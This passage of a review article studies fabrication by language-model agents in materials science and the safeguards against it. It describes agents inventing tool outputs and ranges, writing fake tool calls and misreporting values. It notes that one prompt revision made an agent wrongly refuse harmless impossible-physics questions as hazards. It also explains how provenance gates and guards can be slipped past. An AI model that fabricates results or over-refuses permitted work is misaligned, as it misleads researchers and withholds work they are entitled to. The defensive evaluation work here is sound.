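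These results concern molecules, but *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports a related problem in materials. It covers 25 models and includes tests on band gaps and dielectric constants (a measure of how a material responds to an electric field). Without extra training, the models were often wrong but still concentrated their probability on a narrow set of answers. Training on materials data made the predictions more accurate but did not remove this false confidence. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, which compares two answers, would miss many such errors because the wrong answers would agree.

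### Results of experiments

The strongest evidence on late-2026 models comes from questions about what an experiment found. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 330 problems from current research in universities and industry, some of it unpublished. With its tools switched off, a model reads the setting of a study and must choose the correct outcome or conclusion from a list. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.3%. There were 129 problems that no general-purpose model solved.

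Some problems have several correct options. In 83% of the wrong responses to these problems, the model chose at least one outcome that the study did not report. Chen and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly by choosing plausible outcomes over observed ones.

Models do much better on established knowledge. A small Qwen model scored about 95% on MaScQA, a set of entrance examination questions, but 36.7% on FrontierMat. Further training on materials research raised its FrontierMat score to 55.4%, while its MaScQA score hardly changed. The gap fits the theory of singletons, since examination material appears in many textbooks and a new result appears in one paper or none. However, many FrontierMat problems require prediction or interpretation as well as recall. The scoring also gave no credit for abstaining, so the test does not measure how often these models would volunteer a false result.

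A model can also make a good choice for a simpler reason than its chemical explanation would suggest. Van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, carried out 240 syntheses of eight oxides and measured the purity of each product. They showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of recipes for the same oxide, and it picked the one with the purer product 72% of the time. For the six oxides whose purity depended strongly on temperature, the model still scored 68% when the researchers hid every chemical name, but only 56% when they hid the temperature. It seems to have relied mostly on temperature, so a detailed chemical justification could have had little to do with how it chose.

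### Invented claims in chemical reasoning

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, checked the written reasoning of four open models on twelve tasks, such as working out a molecule from a description. A program extracted each mention of a functional group (a standard cluster of atoms, such as a carboxylic acid) and counted it as fabricated if none of the molecules in the question, the model's answer or the reference answer, where there was one, contained that group.

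Even the most reliable of the four models fabricated about 14% of its claims. Getting the answer right made little difference to how often models fabricated. When the model Chem-R produced exactly the right molecule from a description, its reasoning still contained at least one fabricated group about 31% of the time.

Many of these false claims did not affect the answer because the model made little use of them. When the researchers replaced the groups named in Chem-R's reasoning with wrong ones, only 5.1% of its correct answers became wrong, compared with 41.3% when they made the same change to the question. The model also drafted pieces of the molecule in a chemical notation as part of its reasoning, and errors in these drafts changed more answers than errors in the named groups did.

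Li and colleagues also tracked the fabrication rate through Chem-R's training. The general model it started from fabricated 34.7% of its claims. Training on worked chemistry examples lowered the rate to 22.1%, and reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers left it at 22.6%. The researchers then continued the training but rewarded a correct answer only if the reasoning contained no fabricated groups. The rate fell to 4.3%, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

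This method is an alternative to tool grounding, because the checking happens during training and the model needs no tool when it answers. The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain, because the same program supplied the reward and measured the result. That program recognises only the groups and phrasings in its library, so the model could have learned to avoid what the program detects. The retrained model also wrote its complete answer within its reasoning more often (22% of the time, up from 14%), so it may have been choosing a molecule first and then describing it. In that case, its claims would be true but would not have helped it reach the answer. The experiment also covers only one family of small models.

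The method also suits some claims better than others. A model can learn to identify functional groups correctly from a molecule's structure, but the band gap of a newly designed crystal can't be read from its formula. A reward for grounded claims could teach a model not to state a band gap it does not know, but the value would still have to come from a measurement or a calculation.

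## How databases, structure builders and simulation codes constrain an answer

In a tool-grounded agent, the language model chooses which materials to examine and writes the answer, but other programs supply the numbers. How tightly the tools constrain the answer depends on how many bad candidates they reject and whether anything stops the model from stating a number that no tool returned.

### One query, step by step

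*Crystalyse* describes a request for "five new stable quaternary compositions", meaning ones with four elements, here potassium (K), yttrium (Y), zirconium (Zr) and oxygen (O). The tools need a starting formula, so the language model proposes some, including K₃Y₃Zr₃O₁₂, which has the same proportions as KYZrO₄.

SMACT, the formula checker, passes KYZrO₄ because one K⁺, one Y³⁺ and one Zr⁴⁺ add up to +8, and four O²⁻ cancel them. KYZrO₅ would fail. But a mixture of K₂O, Y₂O₃ and ZrO₂ in any proportions also balances, so passing the check doesn't show whether the atoms would form one compound or stay as separate oxides.

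Chemeleon then generates 30 crystal structures. It doesn't rule any out, but the agent can choose only among them. The force field MACE-MP-0 relaxes each structure, and the software around it rejects impossible ones, such as those with overlapping atoms. Relaxation stops at the nearest energy minimum, so it rarely turns a poor arrangement into a fundamentally different and better one.

Finally, pymatgen compares the relaxed structures with the hull. The best K₃Y₃Zr₃O₁₂ structure was 51 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom above the hull. Under the paper's thresholds, a compound is stable at zero or below, metastable up to 200 meV and unstable beyond that. K₃Y₃Zr₃O₁₂ is therefore metastable, although the request was for stable compounds. Chemists can make many metastable materials, including diamond, so the candidate could still be worth pursuing.

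The 51 meV figure is uncertain. It came from Crystalyse's "adaptive" mode, which took 172 seconds. The "rigorous" mode, meant to be the most thorough, took 279 seconds, but its best result was 65 meV, and the paper's workflow diagram gives 62 meV. The distance will be too large if the search misses the best structure, and too small if the reference set lacks a competing compound, because the true hull would then be lower. The force field can err in either direction, and its errors don't fully cancel because the candidate's energy comes from the force field while the hull comes from DFT. An example in Crystalyse's online documentation gives an uncertainty of ±45 meV per atom for another compound, which would cover most of the distance from 51 meV to zero.

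None of these steps checks whether a compound is new. A formula missing from the reference set may still appear in the literature. In another task, the agent suggested a solar-cell material that researchers already knew.

The amount of checking also depends on the mode. According to Crystalyse's *Agent System*, SMACT and the hull comparison are part of the rigorous mode. The "creative" mode, which took 69 seconds on this query, generates a few structures and estimates their energies. Its formation energies can be used to compare structures of the same composition, but not to determine whether any of them is stable against competing phases.

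### Instructions to compute or decline

Even after a full set of calculations, the model could misreport a result, writing 15 meV instead of 51 meV. Developers use several safeguards against this, which differ mainly in how much they depend on the model following instructions.

Crystalyse's system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before each request, tells the agent to compute a property or decline to state it. The second of the prompt's four versions made the agent refuse more of the dangerous requests, but the agent also began to treat physically impossible requests, such as one involving a negative absolute temperature, as safety hazards instead of explaining the physics. Changing one instruction can therefore alter behaviour the developer did not mean to change.

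Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) explain in *PEN-STACK* why telling a model not to invent values doesn't guarantee that it won't. They built a set of tools for agents that plan where and how to insert genes into a human genome. When they gave this instruction to models without the tools, two stopped inventing values and a third still invented a few. A developer can't know in advance which model a user will choose, and cost often favours small local models, which have had the least testing. Each change of model therefore requires a new test.

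### Explicit nulls

A database can help prevent invented answers by returning an explicit null when no record matches a query. *AGAPI-Agents* (Lee, Ely and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that connects open models to JARVIS-DFT and other materials tools. On this platform, a query with a fictional entry number or a chemically implausible formula, for example, returns a null, which the agent's planning step must report instead of supplying an answer from memory.

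Nulls also occur for familiar materials. JARVIS-DFT has an entry for copper(I) oxide, Cu₂O, but no band gap from TBmBJ, the functional the agent prefers. An agent that receives an explicit null can report that the value is unavailable, or give the band gap from another functional and name that functional. Omitting the field would signal the missing value less clearly to the model. Returning zero would be worse, because it would mark the material as a metal.

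PEN-STACK makes a similar distinction in its biosecurity screen, which checks designs for hazards such as toxins. If a design has no declared contents that the screen can examine, the screen returns "unassessed" rather than "clear". A materials agent should likewise distinguish between a stability calculation that did not run and one that found no problem.

An explicit null is a stronger safeguard than an instruction alone because software produces it every time, but the model must still report it. The model may also fail to use a value that the database does return. Lee and colleagues found that their agent sometimes replaced the database's critical temperature for a superconductor with one from memory.

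### Refusals and limits on inputs

A tool can also reject questions outside its range. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) presents an agent for a type of metal 3D printing in which a laser melts thin layers of powder. The agent predicts the size of the melted pool and the amount of spatter (droplets that fly out of the pool). It uses polynomials fitted to 279 simulations of one stainless steel, SS316L, at laser powers from 160 to 430 watts and speeds from 100 to 1,500 mm per second.

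If the agent names another alloy, the server returns an error, so the agent can't obtain a prediction for SS316L and present it as one for titanium. The server also returns an error if a predictive model fails to load or run.

Crystalyse's *Tool Integration* shows a riskier way to handle failures. Its sample settings substitute "approximate energy estimates" when the force field fails and simple structure templates when Chemeleon fails. The user then gets a result from a weaker method, which is safe only if the answer names that method.

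AgentAM's server replaces powers and speeds outside the fitted range with the nearest limit, a technique called clamping. A request for 500 watts becomes one for 430 watts, and the reply includes a flag showing the change. Clamping matters because polynomials can be badly wrong outside the data they were fitted to. Some of AgentAM's polynomials contain the fourth power of the speed, so doubling the speed multiplies that term by 16. But the clamped prediction is for a different power or speed than the user requested, and the user will know this only if the agent passes on the flag.

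The agent did pass it on in all 50 test runs with out-of-range inputs. In eight of them, however, the agent also invented a range for the model, such as 160–240 watts. The tool had returned the clamped value but not the full range. When Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani added the range to the tool's output and repeated the test, the agent stated it correctly all 50 times. A tool's reply should therefore include the facts a user is likely to want next. For a crystal, these would include the functional, the database release and which polymorph the record describes.

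### Checking each number against a record

A provenance check examines what the model writes, whereas nulls, refusals and clamping control what it receives. Whenever a tool returns a value, Crystalyse records the value, its unit, the tool that produced it, a hash of the output and the time of the calculation. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If anyone changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches, so a reader can confirm that the stored output is the original. For K₃Y₃Zr₃O₁₂, the record might show 0.051 eV per atom, with pymatgen as the tool.

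Before the answer appears, a program called the render gate finds every number in it and looks for a stored value within 0.001. It can't demand a record for all of them, because an answer also contains numbers such as "five candidates". It therefore sorts them into six classes, using keywords and the surrounding words. Crystalyse's *Render Gate System Documentation* gives examples of the first five:

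| Class | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Material property | A formation energy of −3.456 eV per atom | Needs a matching record |
| Derived | The sum of two calculated energies | Needs a formula and recorded inputs |
| Literature | A band gap credited to a Materials Project entry | Allowed |
| Statistical | 5 out of 10 structures were stable | Allowed |
| Contextual | Battery cathodes usually operate around 3.7 V | Allowed |
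| Unclassified | Any number the rules can't place | Logged for a person to review |

The exemptions could let invented values through. The cue words for the contextual class include "typically", "around" and "reported", so the gate would flag "Band gap: 2.1 eV" but might accept "the reported band gap is around 2.1 eV" as background information. A model could also invent a value and credit it to the Materials Project. The documentation allows such attributions and doesn't describe any step that checks the value against the cited entry.

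Derived values escape the check for a different reason. The gate's registry stores what the tools return, but not the arithmetic that the model then does with those values. An example is the capacity of a battery material, the charge it can store per gram. For one electron per formula unit, it is

C = 26,801 / M,

where C is in milliampere-hours per gram and M is the mass of one mole of the material in grams. Lithium iron phosphate has M = 157.8, which gives 170. No tool returned 170, so the gate finds no record and flags a correct result. If the model wrongly assumed two electrons per formula unit, it would get 340, and the gate would flag that in exactly the same way. The paper treats such flags as expected, because the agent is doing legitimate arithmetic on tool outputs. In practice, a person has to check the arithmetic. Having a calculator tool do it would create a record of each result,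 although the model could still choose the wrong formula.

A match can also occur by chance. The 30 relaxed structures in the K–Y–Zr–O example have energies between −6.57 and −6.37 eV per atom. With a tolerance of 0.001, each stored energy covers about 1% of that range. If the energies are scattered at random, an invented energy in that range has about a 26% chance of matching one of them. The lookup function's documentation gives a default tolerance of 0.01, which would raise the chance to about 96%. Naming the material is optional and wouldn't help here, because all the structures have the same formula. The function also has no input for the property, so an invented band gap of 2.10 eV could in principle match a lattice parameter of 2.10 Å.

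It is also unclear when the gate removes anything. The main text of *Crystalyse* and the software's download page both describe it as blocking any material property without a valid record. The methods section instead describes a "validation mode", in which the gate logs violations but lets them through while the researchers refine its rules. The software's documentation lists separate settings for logging and blocking, so users can apparently choose. The gate removes no numbers from answers in logging mode, so if tests run in that mode produced no fabrications, the prompt and the tools prevented them.

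The logs are still useful for audits. By default, Crystalyse saves the sequence of tool calls, the raw outputs and the final answer. In one documented run on a magnesium–iron oxide, however, the summary listed 16 materials but no energies, although the agent had calculated energies and quoted them in its answer. The program that built the summary had not searched the tool's output deeply enough to find them, so an auditor would have had to open the raw files.

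### Guards outside the model

AgentAM's chat program has a simpler check that, unlike Crystalyse's gate in logging mode, is designed to block answers. If no tool has returned a usable result since the user's last message, the program checks the answer for signs of an invented result. The original rules block any answer that contains a tool call written as ordinary text, a spatter volume in cubic micrometres or melt pool dimensions in micrometres. The user then sees a message that model values are unavailable. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani tested the check on answers they had already collected.

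The guard, however, covers less than a provenance check. It checks only whether any tool returned a result, not whether a particular number came from that result. Once a tool has returned one usable value, the model can alter that value or add another without triggering the guard. The two checks therefore work best together.

The original rules also miss fabrications that don't look like the tool's normal output, such as an invented "spatter index" without a unit. The researchers wrote a broader version that also blocks porosity values, roughness values and recommended laser settings, unless the answer states that no model is available. It caught many more unsupported answers, but still missed most verdicts expressed in words, such as a statement that a setting should work. A rule against such verdicts would have blocked 17 of the 29 legitimate answers that the agent gave without using a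 tool. A materials agent would face the same difficulty, because a program can easily detect "the band gap is 2.1 eV", but "this compound should be stable" can be either a fabricated result or a fair summary of chemical principles.

### Results that cannot exist without a source

The strongest safeguard makes an unsupported value impossible to create by normal means. Programs often pass a band gap as a bare number, with no record of its source. A developer can instead define a type of object that always contains a value and its source. In an example from Rasa, the source consists of a file, a record in that file and a field in that record. The program can't create the object without a source, and it rejects any source that isn't on an approved list. Developers therefore don't have to remember to add a check for each new quantity.

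PEN-STACK applies this idea to 22 tools. Each returns a typed result, an object with fixed fields for the value, its source, its uncertainty, the conditions under which the tool applies and whether the input lay outside them. If a tool can't compute a quantity, the object marks it as a "known-unknown". A DNA sequence from a generative model counts as a candidate, and the program raises an error if an agent tries to turn it into a claim before a separate check against measured data. Equivalent software for materials would block any claim that a Chemeleon structure is stable until a hull calculation has finished.

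PEN-STACK also freezes its results so that a later step can't silently change them. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues tried to break the rules by relabelling a candidate as a claim, changing the recorded source, clearing a warning about an out-of-range input and asserting a candidate directly, but all four attempts failed.

The protection does not extend outside the program. When PEN-STACK sends a result over the web, the recipient gets ordinary data that it can edit. An agent that can run its own code in the same environment can also bypass the freeze or fabricate a result. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues recommend keeping such agents in a separate process and plan to add cryptographic signatures, which would expose later changes to a result.

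The guarantee covers only the typed results, because a model can also write a number directly into an ordinary sentence. A materials agent could narrow this gap by having software fill in the numbers in its report, so that the model writes only the text around them.

### Sourced values that are still wrong

These safeguards all concern where a number came from. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues say that their system governs "provenance and not validity". In the K–Y–Zr–O query, for example, the three hull distances for K₃Y₃Zr₃O₁₂ (51, 62 and 65 meV per atom) could all have complete records, but at most one of them can be the distance of the compound's most stable structure.

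A sourced value can also be irrelevant to the request. PEN-STACK accepts unknown fields in a design request, so if a user misspells a constraint's name, the program discards the constraint without warning. The design can then pass every remaining check and still violate that constraint.

A computed value can also carry the wrong label. In one of its simple tests, Crystalyse reported a formation energy of −7.96 eV per atom for diamond and an energy above hull of 9 meV per atom. ColabFit's *formation-energy* (2022), a standard definition for simulation data, specifies that the reference energies must not come from isolated atoms. For carbon, the usual reference is graphite, its most stable form under normal conditions. Graphite also sets the hull for pure carbon, so diamond's formation energy should equal its energy above hull. The Crystalyse paper gives the measured difference between diamond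 and graphite as about 15–30 meV per atom.

The −7.96 eV figure is probably a cohesive energy, which Matlantis' *Bulk energy* defines as the energy difference between a crystal and its isolated atoms. The measured value for diamond is about 7.4 eV per atom, so the calculation may be reasonable, but its label is wrong. The paper states that the value passed the render gate and had a link to the tool's stored output.

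The same mistake seems to affect the K–Y–Zr–O example. Standard thermochemical tables give a formation energy of about −3.3 eV per atom for the matching mixture of K₂O, Y₂O₃ and ZrO₂. A compound close to the hull should have a similar value, but the paper lists −6.37 to −6.57 eV, nearly twice as large. These values are probably also relative to isolated atoms. The hull distances may still be correct, because a constant offset cancels when a program compares structures with the same composition on the same scale. But someone who compared −6.57 eV with a formation energy from the Materials Project would conclude that the compound was extraordinarily stable.

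A provenance check can't find this error because the number in the answer matches the number from the tool, but a check based on thermodynamics could. For a pure element, software can test whether the formation energy equals the energy above hull. For a compound, it can calculate the formation energy of the most stable competing mix of phases, add the reported energy above hull, and compare the total with the reported formation energy.

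## Experiments that switch tools on and off and count fabrications

Researchers can test whether tools reduce fabrication by asking a model the same questions with its tools on and off and counting the invented answers each time. According to the theory of hallucination, models should fabricate mainly where a tool is missing, fails or returns nothing. Three teams have made this on-off comparison, in materials science, genome writing and metal 3D printing, each using a system it had built. Crystalyse's developers have run related tests on their own system.

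### Questions with no true answer

Lee and colleagues wrote 30 prompts about materials that do not exist in the JARVIS-DFT database. Some used fictional entry numbers, such as JVASP-999999, and others used implausible formulas, such as Pb₃As₄ and Au₂Pt₃O₇. The researchers gave each prompt to the open model GPT-OSS-20B once with the tools of their platform, AGAPI, and once without them.

The model fabricated an answer to one prompt with tools (3%) and to eight without them (27%). Because the samples are small, the exact 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap slightly, running from 0.1% to 17.2% with tools and from 12.3% to 45.9% without. Both versions answered the same prompts, which allows a sharper test based only on the prompts where they differed. If the tool-free version also failed the prompt that produced the one fabrication with tools, there were seven of these, all favouring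 the tools. Otherwise there were nine, with eight favouring the tools. If tools made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 1.6% of the time in the first case and 3.9% in the second. The reduction is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Lee and colleagues call it ninefold, which comes from dividing the rounded percentages, but the counts give an eightfold reduction.

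The unclear answers are a bigger problem than the sample size. Twelve answers with tools and nine without contained neither a number with a unit nor an explicit refusal. Switching the tools on removed seven fabrications but added only four clear refusals, from 13 to 17. AGAPI's planning step is supposed to report every null, but users were clearly told of one in only 17 of 30 cases. The difference in fabrications would disappear if a stricter reader counted seven of the twelve unclear answers with tools as fabrications and none of the nine without.

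Lee and colleagues also wrote 20 prompts that each contained a false premise, and the agent flagged ten (exact interval 27% to 73%). It caught three of four wrong property values, such as a band gap of 5 eV for silicon, and three of four physically incompatible claims, such as gallium arsenide superconducting at 39 K. It caught only one of four wrong crystal structures, two of five contradictory derived quantities, and one of three database entry numbers paired with the wrong formula. The last result is the most surprising because a single lookup exposes that mistake.

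A program scored these answers by searching for phrases such as "however" and "actually". An answer can contain "however" and still accept the user's mistaken premise, or correct the premise without using any of the phrases. Lee and colleagues don't report running this test without tools, so the results don't show whether tools help an agent notice a user's mistakes.

### Filling in a form without tools

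Mahaboob Ali and colleagues tested three models on 40 genome-writing goals, such as inserting a gene at a particular site. Each plan required six quantities (240 per model in total) that, in their system, only the PEN-STACK tools can compute. They include a score for the site's suitability, the number of other sites the enzyme might alter by mistake, and the exact coordinates of the insertion.

The researchers tested the models without tools under two prompts. The "naive" prompt told the model to fill in its "best numeric estimate" for each quantity. The "coached" prompt told it that it had no tools and must write "REFUSE" for any value it could not determine without one. In a third condition, the models could call the tools.

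| Model | Fabricated, naive prompt | Fabricated, coached prompt | Fabricated, with tools | Quantities resolved with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 237 of 240 (98.8%) | 0 | 0 | 81% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-120B | 240 of 240 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 233 of 240 (97.1%) | 5 (2.1%) | 0 | 27% |

Under the naive prompt, many of the values were plainly invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same five scores (0.78, 0.82, 0.85, 2 and 0.19) for two different genes, TTR and PCSK9. Qwen rated the site's suitability as 0.85 in one plan, 9 in another and 95 in a third.

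But the prompt asked for estimates and offered no way to decline. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues describe Nemotron's 100% as strict compliance with the instruction to fill in every field. The result shows that models will complete such a form without warning the user that they have no basis for the numbers, but not how often they would volunteer such numbers. The wording of the request probably explains much of the gap between these rates and the 27% for GPT-OSS-20B, which was answering ordinary questions. On another 30 questions that no tool could answer, the three models filled in 90% to 100% of the fields under the naive prompt. Under the coached prompt, the two larger models filled in none and Qwen filled in 3%.

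Zero fabrications in 240 quantities does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the rate observed in n trials has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% Wilson interval, which the researchers used, contains every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. When the observed rate is zero, the largest such p satisfies

p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

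p = 3.8416/(n + 3.8416),

which is 1.58% for n = 240.

This bound is probably too low, because it treats the 240 quantities as independent when they come from only 40 answers. A model that invents one value in an answer may well invent the others. Counting answers instead of quantities raises the bound to 8.8%. It also raises Qwen's fabrication rate, from 2.1% of values to 12.5% of answers, because its five fabrications fell in five different answers.

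### Taking the tools away from a working agent

An agent can lose its tools when a server fails or a developer makes a configuration error. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani simulated this with AgentAM, their agent for metal 3D printing, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 145 prompts in 14 categories, including simple predictions, unit conversions, constrained searches and questions about unsupported alloys. They ran each prompt five times with the tools and five times without, for 725 runs in each condition.

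The runs without tools kept the agent's usual instructions, which require the model to use the provided tools for every quantitative answer, but had an empty tool list. None of the model's answers mentioned that it had no access to the tools. In 62.9% of the runs, it wrote a tool call as ordinary text and stopped, so a user would have seen code instead of an answer. In another 17.5%, it also made up the tool's reply and reported values from it. One such answer gave a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a confidence interval.

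Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani describe 80% of runs as fabricated, but only 17.5% of runs contained invented results, which could mislead an engineer. The other 62.9% were malfunctions that an engineer would notice immediately. A further 8.3% of runs contained false statements about the predictive model, such as the wrong range of laser powers, so about a quarter of all runs would have given the user false information.

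The usual instructions told the model to use tools it didn't have, which probably encouraged it to imitate tool calls. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a neutral prompt that described only the assistant's role. They also tried a third prompt that added an instruction to say when no model or tool was available and not to invent model outputs. The table covers the 505 runs in each condition that asked for a prediction or recommendation.

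| Answer without tools | Usual prompt | Neutral prompt | Told to admit missing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call written as text | 92.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Prediction presented as output from a model or database | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Other prediction, stated without hedging | 0.8% | 14.7% | 0% |
| Hedged prediction, no admission | 1.6% | 70.9% | 15.6% |
| Admission, then estimates | 0% | 0% | 69.5% |
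| Admission only | 0% | 0% | 10.1% |
| None of these | 4.2% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

Under the neutral prompt, the model gave unsupported predictions in 90% of runs, but it hedged most of them. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues classify qualified estimates separately from fabrications. By that rule, the rate would fall to about 20%. Hedging is still a weak warning, because a reader can't tell whether "roughly 80,000 µm³" is a rounded simulation result or a guess.

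The instruction to admit missing tools barely reduced the number of predictions, and 85% of the answers still contained one. However, unhedged predictions and predictions attributed to a model disappeared, and in most answers the statement that no model was available came before the estimate.

These runs also show that a safeguard can work well only on the kinds of failure its designers have seen. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani designed their answer guard around the usual prompt, where it blocked 82% of all answers. It blocked only 12% under the neutral prompt and 11% when the model was instructed to admit missing tools. Some of those answers were honest and needed no blocking. Among answers that did not admit missing tools, the guard blocked 98% under the usual prompt, 14% under the neutral prompt and 5% under the prompt with instructions to admit them.

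An expanded version of the guard raised those last two figures to 62% and 11%. The researchers added the new rules after running the neutral-prompt tests, so 62% may be too high an estimate for new answers. Neither version blocked any of the 29 legitimate answers the agent gave without using a tool, but with so few answers, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 12%.

### Results with the tools on

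With its tools on, AgentAM gave a spatter value from a tool in 385 runs, and every value was within 1% of the tool's output. All 344 defect classes it reported also matched the tool's output. When a request had a solution, every setting it recommended met the stated constraints.

The agent made more mistakes when interpreting requests. It passed the intended laser power and speed to the tool in 320 of 325 runs. In one of the five failures it read "350 - 100 watts" as a range instead of a subtraction, and in three it turned "a bit over a meter a second" into exactly 1,000 mm/s. Errors like these produce a correct prediction for the wrong setting, so comparing the answer with the tool's output will not catch them.

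When a tool's output lacked information, the agent sometimes made it up, as with the eight ranges it invented for out-of-range inputs. This fits the prediction that fabrication persists where tools provide no information. Other models may also copy tool output less faithfully than Claude Opus 4.5, as GPT-OSS-20B did with superconducting temperatures.

The PEN-STACK results show that an agent can avoid fabrication and still be of little use. In the configuration tested, the tools could supply numbers for only four of the six quantities and returned "known-unknown" for the other two. Of the 160 numbers available across the 40 goals, Nemotron obtained 142, Claude Haiku 129 and Qwen 49. A laboratory that runs a small model on its own computers to save money or protect confidential data might therefore get reports with no fabricated values but with most of the values missing.

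The Crystalyse developers checked 50 responses from their agent, and none contained a material property without a link to a tool. Seven contained other unsourced numbers, such as derived quantities and background figures, which the developers judged benign. By the formula above, zero in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.1%.

The test provides little evidence about the render gate, which was only logging violations. In a related test with eight scenarios, the gate flagged eight values, all of which proved to be false alarms on manual inspection. In one type of false alarm, the gate misread a number from a chemical formula as a property. Since the agent apparently fabricated no properties in either test, neither test could measure how reliably the gate catches fabrications. The developers' test system can run a version of the agent without safeguards, but the main text of *Crystalyse*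 gives no fabrication count for it, so it is unclear how much the safeguards contributed to the count of zero.

### Instructions versus architecture

Most of the reduction in fabrications that Mahaboob Ali and colleagues measured came from prompting, although they argue that grounding removes fabrication and prompting does not. Without any tools, coaching the models in the prompt reduced the total across all three from 710 fabrications to five, which left very few for the tools to prevent.

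Their argument, however, is more about guarantees for untested models than about averages. The principle is sound, but their data are only weak evidence that coaching works on some models and fails on others. They acknowledge that the difference between Qwen's five fabrications and the other models' zero could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

AgentAM supports their case better. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model than Claude Haiku 4.5, to admit that it had no tools, yet it still made predictions without an admission in 16% of answers. But the PEN-STACK prompt supplied an exact word to write in each field, which makes refusing easy, while the AgentAM prompt let the model answer in ordinary prose, where it is easy to add a helpful estimate. The format of the answer may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

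Crystalyse offers further evidence about instructions. Its developers raised the agent's pass rate on 28 adversarial prompts from 57% (16 prompts) to 86% (24 prompts) by rewriting the system prompt three times. The abstract gives these figures alongside the claim that provenance enforcement eliminated invented material properties, but fabrication was only one of the five areas tested, so a pass rate of 86% does not imply a fabrication rate of 14%. An agent could also pass by refusing to design an explosive, helping with a legitimate safety application, favouring abundant elements or explaining why a negative absolute temperature is impossible. Much of the early improvement came from safety, where refusals of openly dangerous requests rose from 12% to 62% in the first revision.

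The developers also used the same 28 prompts to find weaknesses and to measure progress, so the agent's final score is probably higher than it would be on new prompts. They drew the 28 from a published suite of 70, and the other 42 could provide a fresh test.

Some of the Crystalyse prompts pressed the agent to skip its calculations, for example by asking it to "quickly estimate" the bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of gallium nitride. The agent refused 75% of these prompts. Most of the remaining answers discussed impossible cases, such as metallic hydrogen under ordinary conditions, without inventing values.

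An instruction can't supply a missing value. Under the coached prompt, the two larger PEN-STACK models avoided fabrication by giving no values. With tools, they obtained numbers for 54% and 59% of the quantities. For a materials agent, an instruction to decline is easy to add and may prevent most fabrication, but a user who needs the band gap of a new compound still needs a tool. It is hard to tell how much tools reduce fabrication once a model has good instructions, because none of these experiments varied tools and instructions independently. That would require running the same questions with and without tools, under both a neutral and a coached prompt.

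### How the definition affects the count

Mahaboob Ali and colleagues count a value as fabricated if the model states it as fact and no tool call produced it. This rule makes the results without tools look worse than they are. For the gene PCSK9, Claude Haiku placed the insertion at position 55,039,447 on chromosome 1, and Nemotron placed it between 55,505,000 and 55,515,000. The gene starts close to Haiku's position in the current reference genome and within Nemotron's range in the previous version, so both models had probably recalled its real location. Qwen gave a position beyond the end of chromosome 19. The scoring program counted all three as fabrications, so the count does not distinguish a reasonable approximation from an impossible answer. The rule is strict because the question asked for the exact site that PEN-STACK would choose, which none of the models could know.

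The same rule makes the results with tools look better. In PEN-STACK, a value in the final record either comes from a tool or is absent, so by this definition the record cannot contain a fabrication. In seven of the 120 runs with tools, the model answered in prose without calling a tool, and those runs passed because there was nothing to check. The count of zero fabrications confirms that the software works as designed, but it does not independently measure how often the models tell users unsupported things.

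Weaker versions of the problem affect two of the other systems. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani scored faithfulness only for quantities that a tool had returned, so the eight invented ranges did not lower that score. Finding all eight required a separate text search, as the AI raters who judged the agent's behaviour had missed two. Numerical scoring also fails to catch misleading descriptions. In a demonstration outside the benchmark, AgentAM correctly reported a melt pool depth of 142 µm but called it adequate, although it was only 5 µm more than the depth at which the layers fail to fuse. Crystalyse uses the same categories to score numbers as it does in its render gate, so an invented value mistaken for background information would count as benign.

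Lee and colleagues avoided most of this circularity. They judged each answer by its text, using the same categories with the tools on or off, and most of their prompts had no correct number to recall. Their experiment is the smallest of the three comparisons and has the most unclear answers, but its design gives the fairest test of whether tools reduce fabrication. It is also the only one about crystalline materials.

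The choice of models also limits these results. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most capable model in any of the tests, and Crystalyse ran on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025. None of the four teams tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which Chen and colleagues used in their test of experimental results. A newer model might report missing tools more readily, or it might imitate their output more convincingly. The AgentAM and PEN-STACK teams have published their prompts and scoring code, so other researchers could repeat those tests on newer models at little cost.

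## Experiments on whether grounded values are closer to the truth

The experiments so far counted a value as grounded if a tool had returned it, however accurate the tool was. Someone who wants to know about a real crystal also needs the tool's value to be closer to the measured one than the value the model would have recalled. Researchers have tested this for a handful of properties, and tools improved the answers for some and worsened them for others. Several tests also used the tool's own data as the reference, which makes a perfect score easy to get and hard to interpret.

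### Splitting an error into two parts

Lee and colleagues compared the answers of their AGAPI agent with laboratory measurements. They split each error into a part that the agent added and a part that it inherited:

(agent − experiment) = (agent − database) + (database − experiment).

For band gaps (54 materials) and bulk moduli (21 materials), the agent copied the JARVIS-DFT value exactly every time. The first part of the error was therefore zero, and all of the agent's error against experiment came from JARVIS-DFT.

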